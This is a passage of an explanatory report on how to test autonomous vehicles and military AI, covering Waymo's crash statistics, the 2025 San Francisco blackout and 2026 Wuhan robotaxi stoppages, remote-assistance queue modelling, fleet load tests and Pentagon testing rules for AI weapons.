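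The run should also continue after any contact, because a test that ends at the first impact can't show whether the car's next actions are dangerous. In Santa Monica the car stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911. But in an earlier crash, a car from the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Developers can learn to pass a familiar track test, so evaluators should keep some layouts secret. Evaluators can also check the simulator against the track results and, if the two agree, simulate thousands of variations.

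### Shadow mode and safety drivers

In shadow mode, a person drives while the software processes live sensor data and records what it would have done. The developer has to pay for sensors, computers and people to review the data, but the software doesn't control the car, so its errors can't cause a crash. In ordinary traffic, the car encounters situations that nobody would think to stage, such as a driver stopping at a row of cones when the software would have continued into the closed lane.

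A disagreement between the software and the human driver may be the driver's mistake rather than a software error. If they disagree once every ten miles, a 100,000-mile trial will produce 10,000 cases, and reviewing each for two minutes would take more than 300 hours. Shadow mode also has the same basic limit as replay, because the software's decisions never affect what happens next.

In supervised street trials, the software drives, and a trained safety driver takes over if it seems about to make a dangerous mistake. The developer learns how cyclists, impatient drivers and pedestrians respond to the car. The safety drivers' wages make these trials expensive, and the trials expose the public to some of the risk.

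Takeovers by safety drivers make the results of street trials harder to interpret. A nervous driver may often intervene when the car would have coped, while a relaxed one may intervene so rarely that the car looks safer than it is. Engineers can simulate the few seconds after each takeover to estimate whether there would have been a crash without it, if the simulator is good enough. Safety drivers can also fail to prevent a crash, as happened in Tempe when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian with a safety driver at the wheel.

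### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a car fails in a proportion p of encounters, its chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, testers set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 1% limit for the 300 flood approaches came from this rule.

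A Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin on 12 January 2026, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). To show with 95% confidence that such failures happen in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, an operator needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. With one failure, it needs about 4,700 encounters in total.

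A car has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. A car that failed on average once in 2,000 encounters would be within the limit, but would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure.

Total mileage is weak evidence of how well a car handles rare encounters. Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles. A fleet that drove a million miles without a school-bus violation would have had only 200 such encounters, a record consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.5%. Reaching 3,000 encounters would take 15 million miles, or a million hours of safety-driver time at an average of 15 mph.

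At six runs an hour, a track could provide 3,000 runs in about three months. But if every run passes the same bus in the same light, the results are strong evidence only about that situation. Testers have to vary the conditions, and even then the bound applies only to encounters like the ones they staged.

Simulation can produce any number of runs, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the simulator. In the model-car experiment, eight clean simulated runs on the harder layout would have supported a failure rate below 31%, but the real car failed in half of its runs.

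Deaths are even harder to measure because they are so rare. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman uses 100 million miles between fatal crashes as a rough figure for human drivers. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it is at least that safe. When Waymo was providing 50,000 rides a week, he estimated that this would take about 20 years. At the 4 million miles a week its cars were driving by June 2026, it would take about a year and a half. The company would change its software repeatedly during that time, so the oldest miles might no longer be good evidence of the current version's safety.

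### Limited driverless service

Developers cannot drive 300 million miles before their first driverless ride, so they have to rely on weaker evidence when deciding whether to start. They can limit the harm from a mistake by starting with a few cars on slow, familiar streets in good weather. The first passengers may be employees. Developers then add streets, extend hours and admit the public in steps, with a review before each step.

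Removing the safety driver reveals problems that the driver would have solved without anyone noticing. A passenger might leave a door open, or a car might stop in front of a fire station with nobody inside to move it. The developer also finds out whether remote assistance works with real passengers. Some of the harm from an error now falls on people who never agreed to take part, so the city needs a way to stop the service quickly.

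A few good months with 20 cars are weak evidence about rare hazards or about what will happen when 1,000 cars need help at once.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest published record of driverless service. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles driven in five areas through June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. That works out to about three serious crashes instead of 58, and about 180 injury crashes instead of more than 1,000.

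Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that federal rules require. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates. It gives more weight to data from the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

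Without that last adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo concedes that the adjustment is a national estimate and may not fit its cities. The company also can't adjust for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages.

The comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about the freeway construction zones that Waymo's cars entered in November. It also counts only crashes in which something hit the Waymo, so it excludes cases where a stalled taxi delays an ambulance or causes two other cars to collide.

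#### An independent check

For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, repeated the comparison in a different way. They read the description of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known company's name on its side. At least two of the three had to agree.

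In one study, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles. The police-reportable rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, though Waymo had driven too little there for this to mean much.

For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 used by Teoh and colleagues. They didn't correct for unreported human crashes, and they used the wider urban area without giving extra weight to the streets where Waymo drives. Even against their lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with 90% fewer in its own analysis. A large reduction therefore seems well supported, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the method.

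The smaller study's 50 million miles also reveal little about particular dangers. They included only one police-reportable Waymo crash with a pedestrian. The estimated rate was 76% below the human one, but the true difference could plausibly have been anything from 97% lower to 69% higher. Waymo's newer and larger record, with seven injury crashes involving pedestrians against an expected 93, is much stronger evidence of a reduction, but it doesn't give a separate rate for children who run out between queuing cars.

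#### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. A crash involving an empty car puts fewer people at risk, so Waymos can have a lower injury rate without driving any better.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated this effect for driverless cars from several companies. Among fairly serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang excluded empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. This result concerns the share of crashes that cause injury, so it can't simply be subtracted from Waymo's reduction per mile. Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, although Teoh and colleagues point out that extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel it.

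About half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear. Jang found that in serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the other vehicle had usually hit the driverless car. A car that is hit from behind can still have caused the crash by braking abruptly for no good reason, so it makes sense to count needless hard braking during supervised trials, even when nobody hits the car.

Tow records are also easy to misread. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators often tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so treating every tow as a sign of a severe crash would make the automated cars look worse than they are.

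#### Which human drivers to compare with

The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people, and many drive older cars with fewer safety features. Koopman considers this average an easy standard for a new vehicle. The age of the cars seems to explain only a little of Waymo's advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest vehicles. Waymo collaborated on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so the study is not fully independent.

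Excluding drunk drivers is harder because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. The average driver is the right benchmark for asking whether robotaxis reduce crashes on today's roads, while a sober, attentive driver is a better one for asking whether robotaxis are as careful as they should be.

Other critics want to compare robotaxis with professional drivers. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* reports researchers' claim that for-hire drivers are 14 times safer than typical drivers. If that is right, for-hire drivers have about 93% fewer crashes than typical drivers, which would leave Waymo with little or no advantage. Waymo objected to the researchers' definition of a serious injury and to extrapolating its record from one city to another. The second objection is strong, since New York's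 streets and speeds differ from Phoenix's, but it applies equally to any promise of a 95% reduction in New York.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argued in January that robotaxi safety remained unproven. The Argument's reply, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, notes that one of Zipper's sources, Henry Liu, complained that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis". The insurance institute's study, published six months after Zipper's article, largely addresses Liu's complaint for Waymo's surface-street driving up to 2024, although it had to rely on mileage that Waymo chose to publish.

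Waymo's safety record is not evidence that a competitor's car is safe. Other companies publish little or no mileage, and no national rule requires them to. Because reporting is inconsistent, there is no common standard for judging their safety claims, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles. The forum adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries that use a different treaty.

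The drafters chose to require a safety case and a safety management system from manufacturers, rather than rely mainly on a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A safety management system is a set of documented procedures for finding and controlling risks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires evidence from simulation, tracks and real roads, as well as monitoring after release. Draft guidance includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible.

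This approach suits cities better than a single standard course, which developers could learn to pass. But it depends on regulators who can challenge the manufacturer's argument. They should ask which claims rest only on simulation and how often track tests contradicted its predictions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

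Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Regulation 185 would enter into force in about a month. Early 2027 seems more likely, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN vehicle regulation. The United States is not a party to the treaty behind Regulation 185. It is a party to the treaty behind the technical regulation, but that regulation would bind Waymo's American service only if NHTSA wrote it into US rules.

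## Testing a whole fleet against blackouts and lost connections

Most evidence in a safety case concerns individual cars. But a fleet can fail even when each car works as designed, because hundreds of them may need the same staff, network or parking spaces at once.

The average record of individual cars doesn't show the risk that many will get stuck at once. Suppose each of 800 cars is stuck for 1% of its hours on the road. If the cars get stuck independently, about eight will be stuck in a typical hour, and more than 20 in only about one hour in 10,000. If they all get stuck together in one hour out of 100, each car has the same record, but the city has 800 obstructions during that hour.

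### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to remote assistance (human staff who respond to driverless vehicles over a network) to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

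The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but by evening they were sending confirmation requests faster than staff could answer them. The table combines the timeline in Waymo's filing to the state regulator with the one in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
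|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First signals go dark; Waymo reports no notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
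| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of their units; a dispatcher is still on hold with the company at 5:53 |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The backlog can't explain every blockage, since firefighters had to move a car well over two hours before requests surged.

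Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. City records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA warns that these records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

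### How many cars stalled and how many staff could help

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars were in the outage area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After the city's hearing, KQED and SFCTA both reported the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The number of different cars that stalled is not public, but it can't be higher than 829.

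Some of the 1,593 stops had ordinary causes, such as a traffic jam ahead. In over 96% of all the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car by hand, and SFCTA reports at least 63 such retrievals. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city's records show at least four such incidents. The company has withheld the length of the stops.

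Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, according to a company letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The Voice of San Francisco described these 70 as Waymo's "cadre", but the company must employ more than that. Half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Agents can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for, and a specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the police. Neither source gives the number of agents on duty that evening who could answer a question about a dark signal.

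That number alone would not show how large a surge the staff could handle, which also depends on how often the cars ask for help. Seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose this to Senator Edward J. Markey's office, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (March 2026). Waymo did say that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

The senator's report focuses more on transmission delays, which for Waymo are typically about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. These delays could matter if an agent sees an outdated picture of a moving scene, but they made almost no difference to a car that had already waited two minutes for an agent to become available.

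### How a queue can stop half a fleet

A simple queue with invented figures shows how this kind of backlog develops. Suppose 800 cars are driving in a blackout, each moving car meets a dark signal every three minutes, and each of 20 staff needs one minute to answer a request.

If all the cars are moving, they meet 800 / 3 ≈ 267 dark signals a minute. If 5% of these encounters prompt a request, staff receive

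267 × 0.05 ≈ 13 requests a minute.

If each request takes one minute, about 13 of the 20 staff will be busy at any time. Even if requests arrive at random, only about one in 20 will have to wait for a free staff member, and those waits will average less than ten seconds.

If 15% of encounters prompt a request, perhaps because it is now night and the junctions are crowded, the cars send 40 requests a minute and staff can answer only 20. The queue grows, but a waiting car meets no new signals, so the growth slows down. It ends when the cars that are still moving send exactly 20 requests a minute. If M cars are moving,

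M / 3 × 0.15 = 20, so M = 400.

The other 400 cars are stopped. Agents are dealing with 20 of them and 380 are in the queue, so each car waits about 19 minutes for an answer that takes one minute.

Tripling the request rate raised the number of stopped cars from about 13 to 400. The tipping point is a request rate of about 7.7%, when all 20 staff are always busy. At 10%, about 200 cars would be stopped.

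The queue also grows quickly. At the 15% rate, about 160 cars would be stopped after ten minutes and about 375 after 55 minutes, the time Waymo took to suspend service after its requests surged. If the rate then fell back to 5%, staff would need roughly another 40 minutes to clear the queue.

Adding cars without adding staff would not improve the service. With 1,600 cars, 400 would still be moving and 1,200 would be stopped. But a trial with 20 cars would keep only about one agent busy at the 15% rate, so the operator could run it through a blackout without noticing a problem.

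A real queue could be worse than this one, because a stopped car can block others that don't need help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in the order they arrive may then waste time, since an agent who tells the third car in a line to go achieves nothing until the first two move. Smith suspects that companies generally lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many.

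### Waymo's account, its critics and its repairs

Koopman told Fortune that the stoppage was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

The queue example supports his main point, since every car in it follows its instructions. But the software was also partly at fault, because its designers chose to make cars ask for confirmation at dark signals and let them wait in the road for an answer. With better software, a shortage of staff would have delayed passengers without blocking junctions.

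An earlier suspension would probably have helped, though it would not have cleared the streets immediately. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the hearing that the company did not cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. The city's reports peaked after the suspension, which suggests that the operator has to act before the queue gets long.

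The city's main complaint was that its emergency crews had to do Waymo's work. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency department, said they had become "a default roadside assistance", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the same hotline during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. The problem continued until the mayor texted the company.

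Waymo accepted much of this criticism. Cooper said "we did not perform well" (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, more training for hotline staff and a way to rank urgent problems. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there don't need to ask before crossing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

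Letting cars cross without first contacting staff is probably the most effective fix because it removes the requests that overloaded them, but it also removes a human check. Waymo could estimate the added risk from its own records by counting how often an agent told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If that happened in two of every 1,000 requests, there could be up to two more unsafe crossings for every 1,000 requests eliminated. The fix also depends on the network, since a car that has lost its connection can't receive the message about the blackout.

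The Fourth of July showed that a fix for dark signals doesn't prevent other kinds of gridlock. After the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymos in and around the Presidio, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), though SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number at around a dozen. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. At one junction, a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*), unplanned road closures. The mayor then contacted the state about the cars' part in the gridlock, according to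 Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026).

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some were inside for nearly two hours. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and said that nobody was hurt, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), from a Korean trade paper, adds that the emergency call function failed in some cars and that rear-end collisions were reported.

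The police blamed a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), claims that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made each one stop where it was. This explanation fits the reports, but it isn't an official finding, and the authorities don't appear to have published a fuller one. If it is correct, Wuhan needed a different fix from San Francisco, because extra staff can shorten a queue of requests but can't help cars that have no connection to them.

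China then suspended new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times (*China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). The pause stopped companies from adding cars or expanding to new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*). China was issuing permits again by 23 July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Apollo Go's service in Wuhan was still suspended and most of its cars there sat covered in remote car parks, according to a commentary on 凤凰网. The commentary also describes a draft national standard, completed in June, that would require a car's onboard system to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance.

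### Load tests for remote assistance

An operator can test how many requests its staff can handle without waiting for a blackout. Testers simulate a fleet and send its requests, with recorded or artificial scenes, to real agents through the normal software. They raise the request rate in steps until the system fails, so that the operator knows the limit. The simulated cars should wait for their answers and block one another, as real ones would.

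Testers should record how many cars are stopped, how long the slowest requests take and how long the system needs to recover. They should also check the remote agents' answers. In some scenes the right answer should be "don't go", so that testers can count how often a hurried agent gets it wrong. Wrong answers are a danger even without a surge. The Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin in January had received incorrect information from a remote agent, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

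Waymo's agents serve several cities, so its tests should include two emergencies at once, such as a flood in Texas during a blackout in California. Testers should also count the agents certified for each kind of request separately. If only ten of 70 agents are certified to deal with police officers, the other 60 can't help when requests from officers pile up.

For a fleet of 800 cars, an operator might set these pass marks, which are again only illustrative:

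- At three times the requests of the busiest ordinary hour, agents answer 95% within 30 seconds, and their error rate is no higher than usual.
- When requests exceed what the staff can handle, an alarm sounds within two minutes, and the service stops accepting rides within five.
- At no point in the test are more than 20 cars blocking a lane for longer than two minutes.

A load test like this would very probably have exposed the weakness in San Francisco if it had included a large blackout. The operator should repeat the test before each major expansion, using the planned number of cars. San Francisco has asked the state for emergency plans and exercises that become more demanding as the fleet grows.

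### Cutting the network and the power

Testers need to cut the network connection at several points, because the number of cars affected depends on where the failure occurs. A broken modem isolates one car, a failed mobile network isolates a district, and a fault in the company's servers could isolate its whole fleet. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it has backup arrangements between its four assistance centres and that a car without a stable connection looks for a safe place to pull over. Motional and Nuro, two other American developers, make similar claims.

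On a closed track, testers can check whether a car parks itself when they disconnect it in awkward places, such as inside a junction or on an elevated road without a shoulder. They then have to simulate the whole fleet losing its connection at once, because one car can usually find a parking space, but 100 cars in the same district may compete for 60 spaces. A weak connection needs a separate test, because a car that reconnects every few seconds may keep waiting for help instead of parking.

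When the network returns, every waiting car may send a request in the same second, so the test should continue through the recovery. The operator may have to reconnect the cars in groups. Testers should also press the emergency button in each car while the main connection is down. If the button relies on that connection, passengers cannot use it to call for help when they are most likely to need it.

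Waymo's own facilities lost power during the blackout, so a test plan should check whether depot gates, chargers and staff computers still work without mains power. The operator also has to calculate how long a recall would take. If its depots can take in four cars a minute, recalling 800 cars would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and some may run out of charge in traffic before they arrive. Phone masts may also fail some hours into a blackout, when their backup batteries run down. The most realistic test therefore starts with the traffic lights out and cuts the network later, during the recall.

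### Drills with fire crews and police

The city's emergency services should help plan the drills, because they know which streets they need. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented emergency hour by hour, is cheap and can reveal that two organisations each expect the other to move the cars. It can't show how long a caller will wait on hold, so the operator also needs live drills.

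In one drill, ten dispatchers could call the hotline at once, without warning, while the load test keeps the remote staff busy. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the San Francisco hearing, said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. Testers should also time how long a useful response takes, because a call handler who picks up in ten seconds may still be unable to move the car.

Fire crews could then practise with real cars on a closed street. According to SFMTA, firefighters blocked by a Waymo first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If staff can't move the car remotely, the company may release it for a firefighter to drive. Crews should time each step and repeat the drill with the network down, when reaching the company and getting the car released might be impossible.

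The city can also send an "avoid the area" message during a drill and check whether cars already inside the area leave. At the fire near Grant Avenue, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a dispatcher was still trying to get a Waymo removed at 5:53.

### Stopping without blocking the road

Smith has argued for four years that the SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard for where and how a vehicle stops. In his view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

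The pass mark for stops also has to change when many cars may stop together. The invented specification for wet streets required a car to be clear of junctions and crossings after at least 95% of its stops. If 800 cars stopped during a blackout, that standard would allow 40 of them to block a junction or crossing. A fleet therefore also needs a limit on total obstruction, measured for example in minutes of blocked lane, with a stricter limit near fire stations and hospitals.

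To meet such a limit, a car would have to look for a parking place before it needs one. It could cross the dark junction and wait for advice on the far side, or turn into a side street if it can't cross safely. Testers should include a few cases where one of the operator's cars has broken down, and check that the cars behind go around it.

Some cars will still stop in the road, so the operator needs people nearby who can move them. If 800 cars stop and 4% need manual retrieval, crews will have to move 32 cars. Eight two-person crews would need two hours to do this at 30 minutes per car, including the drive through gridlock.

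## Testing military AI for urban operations

In a war, some people on the street are trying to make the AI system fail, and they can learn from each attempt. Drills with fire crews do not test for this, because they are run on the assumption that everyone involved wants the system to work.

### How war differs from civil use

A detector's average error rate is a poor guide to its performance against an opponent who has had time to experiment. Suppose a drone's detector misses 2% of military vehicles, all of them parked under striped awnings. That error is small if drivers park at random. But once an opponent notices which vehicles survive, he can park every vehicle under a striped awning, and the miss rate will approach 100% without any change to the model.

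Fighters in a city live among civilians, and often wear the same clothes and drive the same vans. A false face match in London usually leads to a short conversation, but in a war it can get the person and everyone nearby killed.

Buildings block radio and satellite signals, and an opponent can jam the remaining signals or send false position data. Representative data is also scarce. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that developers can film pedestrians and streetlights from many angles far more easily than they can film Russian or Chinese missiles. Armed forces may have a lot of overhead imagery but very little of any other kind.

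Finally, testers may have no ground truth after the event. Investigators of a robotaxi crash can examine the car and interview witnesses, but after a strike in a contested district, the attacking side may be unable to reach the rubble. Video can show that the bomb hit the intended building, but not whether the intended people were inside.

### The Air Force's missile detector

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

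In Simpson's account, the 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, although people sometimes retell it as a measured accuracy that fell to 25%. He gave no sample size. If the program had been right on five of 20 images, its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 49%.

The number of missiles and the viewing angle changed together, so the result can't show which caused the failure. Testers could have separated the two effects by using images of one missile and of several missiles, each taken obliquely and from overhead. If the program failed on every overhead image, it would need more overhead training data. If it failed only on groups, the problem would be telling neighbouring objects apart.

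Testers should also check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. About 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence should be right. Showing analysts only detections above 80% confidence would have given little protection in this case, because the program assigned high confidence to wrong detections.

Maven, a more widely used system, is the Pentagon's main AI programme for analysing imagery and other intelligence. It correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are more useful than Simpson's remark because they include a human comparison. But they are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they may not describe the current software, and the summary doesn't separate objects Maven missed from those it mislabelled.

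### Developmental and operational tests

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. Government testers measure what it can do, look for its limits and report defects while they are still fairly cheap to fix. Later, in operational testing, ordinary troops try to do their job with the system in realistic conditions, including against an opponent.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives nonbinding advice for the developmental stage. Its most useful recommendation is to measure average and worst-case performance separately.

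Conventional test plans measure a system at selected points and assume that it behaves similarly in between. This works for aircraft because their behaviour mostly changes smoothly and engineers understand the exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. Machine learning models, however, can fail suddenly in the middle of their normal range. For example, a vehicle detector flown at 50, 100 and 150 metres might be 95% accurate at each height but mistake rooftop water tanks for vans at 120 metres. The guidebook therefore recommends a sequence of adversarial tests, in which testers use each result to choose the next test and search for failures between the planned points.

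The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers at the operational stage to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. Live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is, must cover data poisoning and evasion. Testers must also assess whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time.

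The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until test methods for them mature. It therefore covers a vehicle detector but not a language model that drafts a plan of attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes the effects of jamming and decoys, so hitting a decoy counts as a failure even though the enemy caused it.

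An AI-enabled weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. It can't reach an operator from a street with no signal, so testers should cut the link in the middle of an attack and check that the weapon stops.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. In the second review, they verify that tests have covered possible enemy action, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that somebody will monitor changes in its environment and data. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithm, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures change substantially. A weapon approved for open desert would therefore probably need new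 approval for use in a crowded city.

The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects from the senior reviews, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. Scharre (2023) noted in his annotated copy that the earlier edition required testing to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, whereas the current one requires "sufficient confidence". The new wording more accurately reflects what tests can show, but the directive gives no maximum error rate, so officials can disagree about what is sufficient.

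The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so software that proposes targets to a human planner is probably outside it, even if the planner accepts nearly all of them.

### What has changed since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He expected this to save more than $300 million a year. The order left the test manual in place but reduced the number of people who can check whether programmes follow it.

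A Pentagon memo of January 2026 called for an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy set a goal of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The board can't waive operational testing of major weapons, because federal law requires it. The directive and the manual are department policies, so they may be easier to waive.

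The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, calls for both speed and rigorous testing. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The directive's update was still under review in September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays The Washington Post. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. Commanders therefore need test results they can understand.

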